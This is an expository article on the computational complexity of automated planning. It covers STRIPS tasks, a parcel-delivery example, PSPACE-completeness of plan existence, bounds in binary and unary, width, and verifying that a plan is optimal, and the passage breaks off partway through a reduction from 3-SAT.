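# Finding, verifying and approximating optimal plans: computational complexity and what people can check

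## Planning tasks, optimal plans and measures of difficulty

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that receives a description of the present situation, the available actions and a goal. It returns either a sequence of actions that reaches the goal or a report that none exists. Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell wrote an early predecessor, the General Problem Solver, in 1959. The field still separates the problem, which is supplied as data, from a generic solving method, and Helmert and Röger (2025) trace this separation to the General Problem Solver in *What is Planning?*. The same planner can therefore work on satellite photography and on the card game FreeCell.

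Classical planning is the simplest form of planning. A single agent knows the starting situation completely, each of its actions has exactly one outcome, and only those actions change anything. The standard notation is a simplified version of the input language of STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a planner from 1971 that is itself long obsolete. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), STRIPS was the main problem-solving component of Shakey, a wheeled robot at the institute that moved between locations, pushed objects and used them to block or unblock doors.

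### STRIPS tasks and plans

A STRIPS planning task consists of a set of true-or-false facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true, and every fact outside the set is false. The goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them satisfies it. Each action a has a set pre(a) of preconditions, a set add(a) of facts it makes true, a set del(a) of facts it makes false, and a cost.

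Speck (2022), in *The STRIPS Planning Formalism*, gives the rule for executing an action. The robot can apply a in state s only if every precondition is true in s. The next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

or in words: remove the deleted facts, then add the added ones. The order matters when an action deletes and adds the same fact. Take a carelessly written action "move from A to A", which deletes "robot in A" and adds it again. Under the rule above the robot ends up in A. Under the reverse order, which Aiello and Georgievski's notes happen to use, it ends up nowhere. Some definitions avoid the issue by forbidding such actions, as Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, do.

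A valid plan is a sequence of actions that the robot can execute from the initial state and that ends in a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost, and a task may have several. If every action costs 1, the optimal plans are the shortest valid plans.

### The parcel example

Rooms A, B and C lie in a row, so the only way from A to C is through B. A robot and two parcels start in A. Both parcels must reach C, the robot can hold both at once, and every action costs 1. Eleven facts describe the situation: three for the robot's position, and four for each parcel, which is in A, in B, in C or in the robot's grip. There are sixteen actions of three kinds.

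| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up parcel 1 in A | robot in A, parcel 1 in A | parcel 1 held | parcel 1 in A |
| Move from A to B | robot in A | robot in B | robot in A |
| Drop parcel 1 in C | robot in C, parcel 1 held | parcel 1 in C | parcel 1 held |

The initial state is {robot in A, parcel 1 in A, parcel 2 in A}. Picking up parcel 1 removes "parcel 1 in A" and adds "parcel 1 held". If the robot then picks up parcel 2, moves to B, moves to C and drops both parcels, it reaches the goal in 6 actions. It could also pick up one parcel, make two moves to C, drop the parcel, make two moves back to A, and repeat the first four actions with the other parcel. That plan is also valid but takes 10 actions.

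The minimum is six actions. Each parcel starts in A and changes rooms only while the robot is holding it, so the plan must contain a pickup for each. Only a drop makes "parcel in C" true, so the plan must also contain a drop for each. The robot needs two moves to get from A to C. Pickups, drops and moves are separate actions, so every valid plan has at least 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 actions.

Looking for wasted steps in the 10-action plan would not have revealed this. The lecture slides *State-Space Search and the STRIPS Planner* call a plan redundant if some of its actions can be removed and the rest still solve the task. The 10-action plan is not redundant. Removing one or more of its actions always leaves a plan that fails, because the robot has to come back for the second parcel once it has left it behind. The better plan has its actions in a different order, so it can't be reached by removing actions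 from this one.

The optimum also depends on small details of the description. Planning tasks with a one-handed robot often include a fact stating that the hand is free, as in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025). If every pickup in the parcel example required and deleted "hand free", and every drop restored it, the 6-action plan would be invalid and the 10-action plan would be optimal. Action costs can matter too. If the original example included a direct lift from A to C at a cost of 10, the shortest plan would have 5 actions and cost 14, but the 6-action plan would still be optimal.

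The robot can be in three places and each of the two parcels in four, which makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states. With ten parcels, and a robot that can hold them all, there are 3 × 4¹⁰ = 3,145,728 states, but the written description grows only from 11 facts and 16 actions to 43 facts and 64 actions. This gap between the size of the description and the number of states causes most of the difficulty in planning. A computer can list three million states quickly, but Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, which would take nearly 700 years to list at two billion a second. Helmert and Röger mention standard benchmark tasks with more than 10²⁰⁰ states.

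The counting proof, however, stays about as simple as the number of states grows. Ten parcels need ten pickups, ten drops and two moves, so 22 actions are optimal, and a person can see that without examining any of the three million states. Other tasks are not guaranteed to have such a convenient proof.

### Five questions about a plan

People who ask whether a robot "has a good plan" may mean quite different things, and the difficulty depends heavily on which.

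| Name | Question | In the parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan existence | Does the task have any valid plan? | Yes; the 10-action plan is enough to show it |
| Bounded plan existence | Does it have a valid plan of cost at most K? | Yes for K = 6, no for K = 5 |
| Plan validation | Is this given plan valid? | Yes for both plans, by simulating them |
| Optimality verification | Is no valid plan cheaper than this one? | Yes for 6 actions, no for 10 |
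| Approximation | Does a method always stay within a stated multiple of the optimal cost? | Yes for one parcel at a time, with a factor of 3 |

Plan existence and bounded plan existence are the yes-or-no versions of finding any plan and finding an optimal one. Helmert and Röger (2025) show in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that the bounded question is at least as hard as the unbounded one. A plan never needs to visit the same state twice, so if a task with N states has a plan, it has one with at most N − 1 actions. Setting the bound K high enough therefore turns the bounded question into the unbounded one. Someone who can answer the bounded question for every K can also find the optimal cost by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

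Validation is the easiest of these tasks. Starting from the initial state, the checker tests each action's preconditions and applies the update rule, then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. The work grows in proportion to the length of the plan, and the checker considers only the actions in the plan.

Verifying that a plan is optimal requires ruling out every shorter plan. The 6-action plan shows that K = 6 is achievable, but it doesn't show whether K = 5 is. To rule out K = 5, the supervisor needs an exhaustive search or an argument such as the count of pickups, drops and moves.

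Carrying n parcels one at a time takes 6n − 2 actions, while an optimal plan takes 2n + 2. The ratio is 1 for one parcel, 10/6 for two and 58/22 for ten, and it keeps rising but never reaches 3. An approximation guarantee such as this bound of 3 covers a whole family of tasks and can be quite loose for any one of them.

The robot's supervisor might reasonably be content with any valid plan, since it delivers the parcels, but the minimum matters when another decision depends on it. Suppose the battery lasts for eight actions and the robot proposes ten. If ten is optimal, the supervisor has to change the task, by sending a second robot or leaving a parcel for tomorrow, but if six is possible, the supervisor only needs a better plan. Pozanco and colleagues discuss similar changes for a truck with two packages to deliver. A second truck would save it trips back and forth, and a truck short of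 gas might deliver only one package. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on the optimal plan for the original task.

Unexplained extra actions can also indicate a fault or a mismatch between the robot's model and the supervisor's. A robot that makes two trips where one would do may have a damaged gripper, or may be planning with a "hand free" fact that the supervisor doesn't know about. A proof of optimality covers only the task as written. If the door between B and C is locked but the task description omits this, the 6-action plan still counts as optimal.

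### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, using the worst input of each size. For planning, the input is the written task with its facts and actions. Searching through all the states takes polynomial time in the number of states, as Helmert and Röger note, but that number can be exponential in the number of facts. The question is whether a better method can avoid this exponential growth.

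Plan validation is in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k, where n is the size of the input.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but no known method for finding such a group is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

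coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. An example is checking the claim that Facebook contains no such group of 300. One such group would refute the claim, but nobody knows how to give a short proof of such claims for every network where they are true. Likewise, a single cheaper plan refutes the claim that a plan is optimal, and optimality verification is in coNP when every action costs 1.

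PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, each of the 43 facts in the ten-parcel task can be true or false, which gives about 8.8 trillion combinations, and a program can step through all of them while storing only the current one. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that plan existence and bounded plan existence are both PSPACE-complete.

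A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) gives an example of such a translation, turning the question of whether a map can be coloured with three colours into a logical formula. The formula has three true-or-false variables for each country, one per colour, and requires that each country has a colour and that no two neighbours share one. Some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula exactly when the colouring exists. A fast method for satisfying formulas would therefore give a fast method for colouring maps, and a fast method for a complete problem would give one for every problem in its class.

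P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of these lie inside PSPACE because a program can try all candidate proofs one after another, reusing the same memory for each. Nobody has proved that any of these classes are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that P versus NP was still open in December 2026. NP versus coNP was therefore open too, since a proof that those two differ would also separate P from NP. In 2016 Rintanen described even P ≠ PSPACE as unproved but safe to assume in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow judges in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent after the same news. "Planning is PSPACE-complete"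 therefore means that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every planning task unless P = PSPACE.

Completeness does not determine a problem's running time either. Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas built from clauses of three variables, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, but this has had no practical effect so far. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) examined a parallel result from OpenAI and found that its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

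Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard a particular task is. The parcel tasks are instances of a PSPACE-complete problem, but a child could solve them. Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that methods for NP-complete problems are now good enough that people rarely come across an instance they can't solve unless they look for one. In planning, one search method finds optimal plans in polynomial time on all tasks whose "width", a measure of how many facts it must track together, stays below a fixed bound. Many benchmark domains have small width when the goal is a single fact. But recognising an easy task can itself be hard. Nguyen reports in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) that for one definition of width, testing whether a task's width is at most a given number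 is coNP-complete if the number is fixed and PSPACE-complete if it is part of the input.

### Admissible heuristics and A* search

Planners that look for optimal plans usually avoid visiting every state by using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Its value is then a lower bound, meaning that every plan from that state to the goal must cost at least that much.

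The counting proof for the parcels gives a heuristic with little change. In any state with an undelivered parcel, the heuristic adds the pickups still needed, the drops still needed and the number of moves between the robot and C. In the initial state this gives 6, which is exact. After the robot has delivered one parcel and left the other in A, it gives only 2, for one pickup and one drop. Six actions actually remain, because the heuristic leaves out the four moves to A and back. It is still admissible because it never overestimates the number of actions remaining.

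Adding the three counts is safe because no action reduces two of them at once. If one did, the sum could be too high. Cost partitioning, a general technique, splits each action's cost among several estimates so that their sum remains a lower bound. Research on it continues, and *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) applies machine learning to it.

For each state it has reached, A* search adds the cost of getting there to the heuristic value, and it always continues from the state with the smallest total. If the robot sets off with one parcel, the total stays at 6 while it walks to C and drops the parcel. After its first step back to B, the cost so far is 5 and the heuristic value is 3, so the total rises to 8. The plan that carries both parcels has a total of 6 all the way to the goal, so A* finishes it and never continues from the state with 8. A* can then stop, because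 each total is a lower bound on the cost of every plan through that state, and none of the states it has yet to continue from has a total below 6.

A perfect heuristic, one that always equals the true remaining cost, would make the search trivial. At each step, the robot would only have to pick an action whose cost plus the remaining cost afterwards equals the current remaining cost. The lecture slides *Automated Planning* conclude that computing the perfect heuristic must be hard because finding optimal plans is hard, so planners have to use estimates. With weaker estimates, A* must examine more states, and Rintanen lists its time and memory use as exponential in the worst case.

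A finished A* run establishes that its plan is optimal, provided the heuristic is admissible and the program has no bugs. The evidence is the full list of states the run reached, with their totals. For two parcels, the list has at most 48 entries, and a patient person could check them all. For ten parcels it may have millions, and the robot's supervisor would normally see only the plan.

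## A Turing machine written as a planning task

A* can leave behind a list of millions of states. Better methods make such lists unnecessary for some tasks, but the main reason to doubt that any method can do so for planning in general is a theorem in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994). The paper shows how to rewrite any computation that needs only polynomial memory as a STRIPS task. The task has a plan exactly when the computation answers "yes", so a fast test for plan existence would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

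### Tape, head and rules

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands over one cell. The machine is always in one of finitely many machine states. For a given machine state and symbol under the head, each rule specifies a new machine state, a symbol to write and a direction for the head to move. The machine accepts its input if it reaches a special accepting machine state.

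Here is a small machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It starts in the machine state "even" on the first cell and never changes a symbol.

| Machine state | Symbol read | New machine state | Head moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | right |
| even | 1 | odd | right |
| odd | 0 | odd | right |
| odd | 1 | even | right |
| even | blank | accept | right |

There is no rule for "odd" and a blank, so a string with an odd number of 1s leaves the machine stuck.

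*Planning and Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Helmert and Röger (2025), translates a Turing machine into a planning task with one fact for each machine state, one for each head position, and one for each combination of a cell and a symbol. For the input 101, the machine needs four cells and the head ends one position beyond them, so there are 3 + 5 + 12 = 20 facts. The initial state is {machine in "even", head at cell 1, cell 1 holds 1, cell 2 holds 0, cell 3 holds 1, cell 4 is blank}, and the goal is {machine in "accept"}.

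Each rule becomes one action per cell, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 actions. The action for the second rule at cell 1 looks like this:

- preconditions: machine in "even", head at cell 1, cell 1 holds 1
- deletes: machine in "even", head at cell 1, cell 1 holds 1
- adds: machine in "odd", head at cell 2, cell 1 holds 1

The action deletes "cell 1 holds 1" and adds it back, because the machine writes the symbol it just read. The fact remains true because deletions come before additions.

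The task for input 101 has a plan of four actions, one for each step of the machine. For input 100, the machine reaches the blank in state "odd", where no action is applicable, so the task has no plan.

At most one action is applicable at any time, because the machine is in one state, its head is in one place and each cell holds one symbol. The planner has no choices to make and can only follow the machine to see where it ends up. So planning can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE even when there is never more than one available action.

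The translation also has to be short. A machine that uses p(n) cells on an input of length n gets one action per rule and cell, and the number of rules does not grow with the input, so the task is only polynomially larger than the input. The computation may be far longer, because even a few dozen cells can hold an enormous number of strings and the machine may go through most of them before it stops.

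Bylander's own version splits each step of the machine into three actions. The first removes the fact for the machine state and head position and adds a temporary fact that records the cell, the machine state and the symbol. The second rewrites the symbol, and the third replaces the temporary fact with the new machine state and head position. Each action has at most two preconditions and two effects, counting both additions and deletions, so planning is PSPACE-complete even under these limits.

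### Searching for the midpoint

A PSPACE-complete problem must also belong to PSPACE. Plan length makes this harder to show, because a task with n facts can need a plan of up to 2ⁿ − 1 actions. Storing such a plan would take exponential memory, so Bylander's procedure never stores it.

The procedure checks whether the robot can get from state S to state T in at most N actions. If N is 1, it checks whether S and T are the same or a single action leads from S to T. Otherwise it tries every possible state M as a midpoint. For each M it calls itself twice, once to check whether the robot can get from S to M in half of the N actions (rounded up), and once to check whether it can get from M to T in the rest.

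With the two parcels and N = 6, the right midpoint is the state where the robot is in B holding both parcels. The robot reaches this state in three actions, two pickups and a move, and the goal in three more. The procedure cannot identify this midpoint in advance, so it tries all the others as well.

The procedure needs very little memory because the second call can reuse the space of the first. The ten-parcel task has 43 facts, so its plans need fewer than 2⁴³ actions, and halving that number 43 times brings it down to 1. The procedure stores one 43-bit midpoint at each level, which takes 43 × 43 = 1,849 bits (about 231 bytes), plus some bookkeeping. However, with up to 2⁴³ midpoints and two calls at each level, it can make up to 2¹⁸⁹² single-action checks, or about 10⁵⁶⁹. PSPACE puts no limit on time, so the procedure still shows that the problem is in PSPACE, even though it is too slow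 to use.

Helmert and Röger give a slightly different argument that also covers action costs. Their procedure guesses one action at a time and stores only the current state and how much of the budget K is left. By Savitch's theorem, a 1970 result based on the same midpoint idea, any such procedure can be converted into one that does not guess and still uses only polynomial memory, so bounded plan existence is also in PSPACE.

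### Bounds in binary and in unary

When the bound K is too high to rule anything out, bounded plan existence becomes the same problem as plan existence, and such a bound takes few digits to write. For the ten-parcel task, 2⁴³ − 1 is high enough. That is 8,796,093,022,207, which has 13 digits in decimal and 43 in binary.

In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) considered a bound written in unary, as a row of K strokes. Bounded plan existence then drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. It is in NP because a plan of at most K actions is at most polynomially longer than the question, so the plan is a short proof that a computer can check by simulation. Nearly the same translation as before shows that it is NP-hard. The machine may now have several rules for the same machine state and symbol, so several actions can be applicable at once, and the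 planner's choice among them corresponds to the machine's guess.

No task has become any easier to solve. The unary bound has only lengthened the input against which complexity theory measures the effort.

A task that counts in binary illustrates the difference. It has n bits, each with one fact for "bit i is 0" and one for "bit i is 1". There are n actions. Action i requires bit i to be 0 and all lower bits to be 1. It sets bit i to 1 and all lower bits to 0, which adds 1 to the binary number. All bits start at 0, and the goal is for all of them to be 1. With three bits, the states are 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, in that order, and the plan is actions 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1.

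In every state except the last, exactly one action is applicable, the one for the lowest bit that is still 0. The task therefore has a single plan, which visits every combination of bits and takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions for n bits, or 1,048,575 for 20 bits. If the bound on plan length is written in binary, it is a row of twenty 1s and the question fits on a page or two, but the only plan that could prove a "yes" is more than a million actions long. In unary, the question itself contains more than a million strokes, so the plan's length is in proportion to it. At one action per second, a robot would need about twelve days to finish the 20-bit task and more than 36 billion years to finish a 60-bit one.

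A very long plan can still be easy to verify. Anyone who reads the counter's twenty actions can see, without following a million steps, that the robot never has a choice and that its plan is therefore optimal. The plan also has a simple pattern. To set the lowest i bits to 1, the robot sets the lowest i − 1 bits, applies action i, and sets the lowest i − 1 bits again. Likewise, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) remark in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that the length of the shortest plan for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle is easy to compute, although writing out the plan takes exponential time.

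A description of the pattern would explain such a plan much better than a list of its actions, but some plans probably have no such description. *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) considers short descriptions from which a program can efficiently produce the actions in order. If every solvable task had at least one plan with such a description, and a computer could verify the description in polynomial time, then NP would equal PSPACE. This is because the description would serve as a short proof that the task has a plan.

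They also show that even a single action of a plan can be hard to compute. For any 3-SAT formula, they build a task that always has a plan, whose first action must declare the formula "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". After "satisfiable", the plan sets the variables and selects a true part of each clause. After "unsatisfiable", it goes through every assignment, as in the counter task, and selects a false clause for each. The wrong first action makes the goal unreachable, so a program that could quickly find the right one could also solve 3-SAT quickly, and P would equal NP. Bäckström and Jonsson compare the planner to a theorem prover that first states a theorem and then proves it.

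Another of their constructions gives every action of the counter a second version that differs only in its effect on one extra fact. With a 20-bit counter, the task then has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ optimal plans, so even numbering them requires serial numbers more than a million bits long.

### Actions with variables

Planners usually receive a lifted description of a task, in which actions are written as schemas with variables. The schema "pick up parcel p in room r" stands for thirty actions when there are ten parcels and three rooms. A schema with v variables, each ranging over c objects, stands for cᵛ actions, so a short description can stand for an exponentially larger task if nothing limits the number of variables.

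Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence for lifted tasks is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Bounded plan existence is only NEXPTIME-complete when the bound is written in binary. NEXPTIME, the exponential counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

Asking for a plan within a bound is now the easier question, again because of the space needed to write the bound. A lifted task can have exponentially many facts and so doubly exponentially many states, and its shortest plan can be doubly exponentially long. A bound with a few dozen digits can't express such a length, so it restricts the question to plans of at most exponential length. A bound large enough not to exclude the shortest plan could need exponentially many digits.

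These results assume that the schemas can differ from task to task. In parcel delivery, however, the three schemas (picking up, moving and dropping) are always the same, and only the rooms and parcels change. Erol and colleagues found that both questions are again in PSPACE when the schemas are fixed in advance.

### Limits on preconditions and effects

Bylander also looked for restrictions that make planning easier. He allowed preconditions to require that a fact be true or that it be false, and called the first kind positive. The table gives his main results.

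| Limit on the task | Plan existence | Bounded plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive preconditions and two effects per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One effect per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No deletions | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions only, one effect per action | polynomial | NP-complete |
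| No preconditions | polynomial | NP-complete |
| One precondition per action, fixed number of goal facts | polynomial | polynomial |

Plans can be exponentially long even when every action has only one effect. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) gives the example of an n-bit counter that uses Gray code, an ordering of the binary numbers in which neighbours differ in one bit. Each of its 2n actions changes a single bit. The counter can only move one step forwards or backwards through the sequence at a time, so the shortest plan from the first number to the last takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions.

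Forbidding deletions does shorten plans. A fact then stays true once it becomes true, so an action that adds nothing new is useless, and a shortest plan has at most as many actions as there are facts. Such a plan is a short proof that the task can be solved, which puts the problem in NP. Finding one can still be hard, because making a fact true may permanently block an action that needs it to be false. Bylander uses this to encode 3-SAT. For each variable, the robot can select "true" only if it has not selected "false", and vice versa, and it can't undo the choice.

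For two rows of the table, a computer can quickly tell whether a plan exists but probably can't quickly find the length of the shortest one. Suppose a robot has to light every corridor of a building, each switch lights up to three corridors, and no switch turns anything off. If any plan works, pressing every switch works. Finding the smallest number of switches that light every corridor is NP-hard, but it takes polynomial time if each switch lights at most two corridors.

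The gap can be much wider than this. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, study tasks in which the dependencies between variables never form a cycle: if changing the door depends on the key, then changing the key never depends on the door, even indirectly. They also require that, for every variable, some chain of actions leads from each value to every other. Plan existence is then in P, while bounded plan existence is PSPACE-complete. We can be sure that a robot can reach the goal in such a task and still have no practical way to find out whether K actions are enough.

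Bylander had guessed that planning would be easier than PSPACE-complete if every action had one effect and at most k preconditions, for some fixed k. Jonsson and colleagues proved that two preconditions are already enough for PSPACE-completeness. Like nested loops in a program, the tasks in their proof force every plan to run through all combinations of values of a set of variables.

That leaves actions with exactly one precondition and one effect. Bylander's results make plan existence NP-hard for them, but whether it is in NP was still open in early 2026, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). It would be in NP if the length of shortest plans never grew faster than polynomially, so the researchers searched for tasks whose shortest plans are as long as possible. They used a SAT solver, a program that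 decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. With five variables, the longest shortest plan they found has 29 actions, while the 32 states would allow up to 31. With six, it has 39 out of a possible 63, and proving that 39 is the maximum took about two weeks on one processor core. They also list families of larger tasks. In the family with the longest shortest plans, length grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, and the task with 16 variables and 65,536 states needs 176 actions. These results suggest that the problem is in NP but do not prove it. The researchers also asked a language model from DeepSeek to complete the proof, but its answer relied on a statement that one of their four-variable examples refutes.

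### Short plans and cheap plans

When a supervisor cares only about short plans, it makes sense to treat the bound k separately from the size of the task, as parameterised complexity does. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input and c is a constant. f may grow very fast, but it depends only on k. Trying every sequence of k actions does not meet this standard. The ten-parcel task has 64 actions, so for k = 22 there are 64²² sequences, or about 5 × 10³⁹.

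Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, summarise results that use plan length as the parameter. Finding a shortest plan is W[2]-complete in general, which is strong evidence against fixed-parameter tractability, though some restricted classes are fixed-parameter tractable. With action costs, the result depends on which numbers are allowed. Aghighi and Bäckström (2015), in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, found that a plan of least cost is no harder to find than a shortest one if all costs are positive whole numbers. If some actions are free or cost a small fraction, the problem is hard even for a fixed budget. This is because a budget of 5 allows at most five actions if each costs at least 1, but any number of free ones.

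These classes may not be a reliable guide in practice. In their paper on binary and unary bounds, Bäckström and Jonsson prove that the bounded question is fixed-parameter tractable whenever the number of actions stays below some fixed function of the bound, however fast that function grows. By this measure, the hard tasks are those with a huge number of actions and a very short plan. But long plans are usually hard for search programs to find, and Bäckström and Jonsson doubt that the measure captures what makes planning hard.

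*Time and Space Bounds for Planning* also estimates running times directly. For tasks with v true-or-false variables and a polynomial number of actions, an algorithm can find an optimal plan in roughly 2ᵛ steps. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that no algorithm can be substantially faster if a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproven, holds.

### Width

Anyone can check Bylander's restrictions by counting preconditions and effects, but these restrictions exclude most tasks of practical interest. Width describes many more of the tasks that planners solve easily, though reading a task's description isn't enough to determine its width.

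The idea comes from a breadth-first search method called IW(k), for iterated width. It reaches states in order of their distance from the start but discards most of them, keeping a new state only if it contains some set of at most k facts that have never been true together before. With N facts there are at most about Nᵏ such sets, so for a fixed k the search takes polynomial time.

Suppose the robot only has to deliver parcel 1 out of the ten. IW(1) fails. It keeps the state in which the robot holds parcel 1 in A and the one in which the robot has walked to B empty-handed. When it then reaches the state in which the robot is in B with parcel 1, it discards that state because every fact in it has been true before. IW(2) keeps the state because "robot in B" and "parcel 1 held" have never been true together, and it goes on to find the optimal plan of four actions.

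Width is the smallest k for which a chain of fact sets, each with at most k facts, leads from facts true in the initial state to the goal. Every shortest plan for one set in the chain must extend by a single action to a shortest plan for the next. If the width is at most k, IW(k) finds an optimal plan.

*Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the definition with three blocks. A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The second-to-last set in the chain has to consist of two facts, "C in the gripper" and "nothing on A". The first fact alone isn't enough, because one of the shortest ways to pick up C is to put B on A first, and then no single action can place C on A.

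Width can also be large for a task that people find trivial. To deliver all ten parcels in 22 actions, the robot must leave A holding all ten. When it arrives in B, the state has eleven facts, and any ten of them were already true together in some earlier state. IW(10) therefore discards this state, so the width is at least 11. At that level the method doesn't help, because there are more sets of eleven facts than the task has states, but a person can still rely on the counting proof.

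An IW(k) run is good evidence that a plan is optimal if the width is known to be small. Otherwise, it shows only that the plan is valid. Computing the width first would help a checker, but Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether the width is at most k is PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input. Their hardness proof is short. A solvable task with N facts has width at most N, and an unsolvable one has infinite width by definition, so deciding whether the width is at most N is the same as deciding whether a plan exists.

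For a fixed k, the problem is coNP-complete, so claims that the width exceeds k have short proofs. Such a proof can consist of plans that reach certain small sets of facts sooner than IW(k) did. Those sets can't be part of a valid chain, and if the remaining sets can't form one, the width must exceed k. The checker would need short proofs that the width is at most k, but nobody knows of any.

In November 2026 Nguyen showed that, unless P = NP, a checker can't estimate the width well in polynomial time, even when given the optimal plan. When a task has only one optimal plan, the usual form of width is the size of the largest set of facts the checker needs at any step. The set for each step is the smallest one whose facts are all true in the plan's current state but not all true in any other state the robot could have reached by then.

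Nguyen starts from a 3-SAT formula and builds a task with m facts called tags and another fact that marks a checkpoint. In the optimal plan, the robot keeps all its tags and reaches the checkpoint after a certain number of actions. The robot can instead take a detour and pick a truth assignment and one tag. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the robot reaches the checkpoint after the same number of actions but without that tag. If not, the robot still has all its tags but has not reached the checkpoint by then.

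If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the checkpoint fact alone distinguishes the optimal plan's state from the others, and the width is 1. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, then for every tag there is another state that matches the optimal plan's state except that it lacks the tag and contains a fact recording its absence. Only the full set of tags rules out all these states, and with the checkpoint fact the width becomes m + 1. The detour adds only one action overall, and the robot never has more than two actions to choose from.

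Since m can be made proportional to the number of facts N, no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish width 1 from a width proportional to N, even when given the only optimal plan. Up to a constant factor, the best upper bound on the width that such a method can guarantee is N, which requires no computation. The robot's supervisor may therefore have the correct plan for a task that IW(1) would solve almost at once and still be unable to tell that the task is easy.

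A proof can sometimes bound the width of every task in a family. Song and colleagues cite proofs by Lipovetzky and Geffner that stacking blocks, delivering packages and solving sliding-tile puzzles all have width at most 2 when the goal is a single fact. A checker who recognises one of these families can rely on the proof instead of computing the width.

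## A finished plan that is claimed to be the shortest

Most tasks do not belong to a family with a known proof, so the robot's supervisor usually has only the task description and the plan to judge from. Suppose the robot hands over a written plan of n actions and claims that no valid plan has fewer actions.

Checking that the plan works is quick, and programs such as the validator VAL do it by simulating the plan. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification*, place this check in P for both grounded descriptions, which list every action separately, and lifted ones. For lifted descriptions, the program must also confirm that each action fits a schema by matching its objects to the schema's variables. A successful simulation does not show that no shorter plan exists.

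### Why only the length matters

Lin and colleagues begin their analysis of optimality verification by observing that the plan's individual actions are irrelevant to it. Once the supervisor has validated a 12-action plan, the plan is optimal exactly when no valid plan has 11 actions or fewer, and the same is true of any other valid 12-action plan. Verifying that a valid plan of n actions is optimal is therefore the complement of bounded plan existence with K = n − 1, which means it is the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

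Writing out a plan of n actions takes at least n symbols, so the bound is effectively in unary. Bounded plan existence with a unary bound is NP-complete, so verifying that a plan is optimal is coNP-complete.

This argument needs a valid plan of K + 1 actions for the supervisor to verify. A question about plans of at most K actions doesn't come with one, but we can add one to the task. For example, a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses can be turned into a task where a robot must tick off every clause. The robot can set each variable to true or false once, and it can tick off any clause that those values make true. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the robot needs at most 500 actions. Otherwise, it can never reach the goal. We then add a slow route of 501 new actions. Each is possible only after the one before it, and the last ticks off all the clauses at once.

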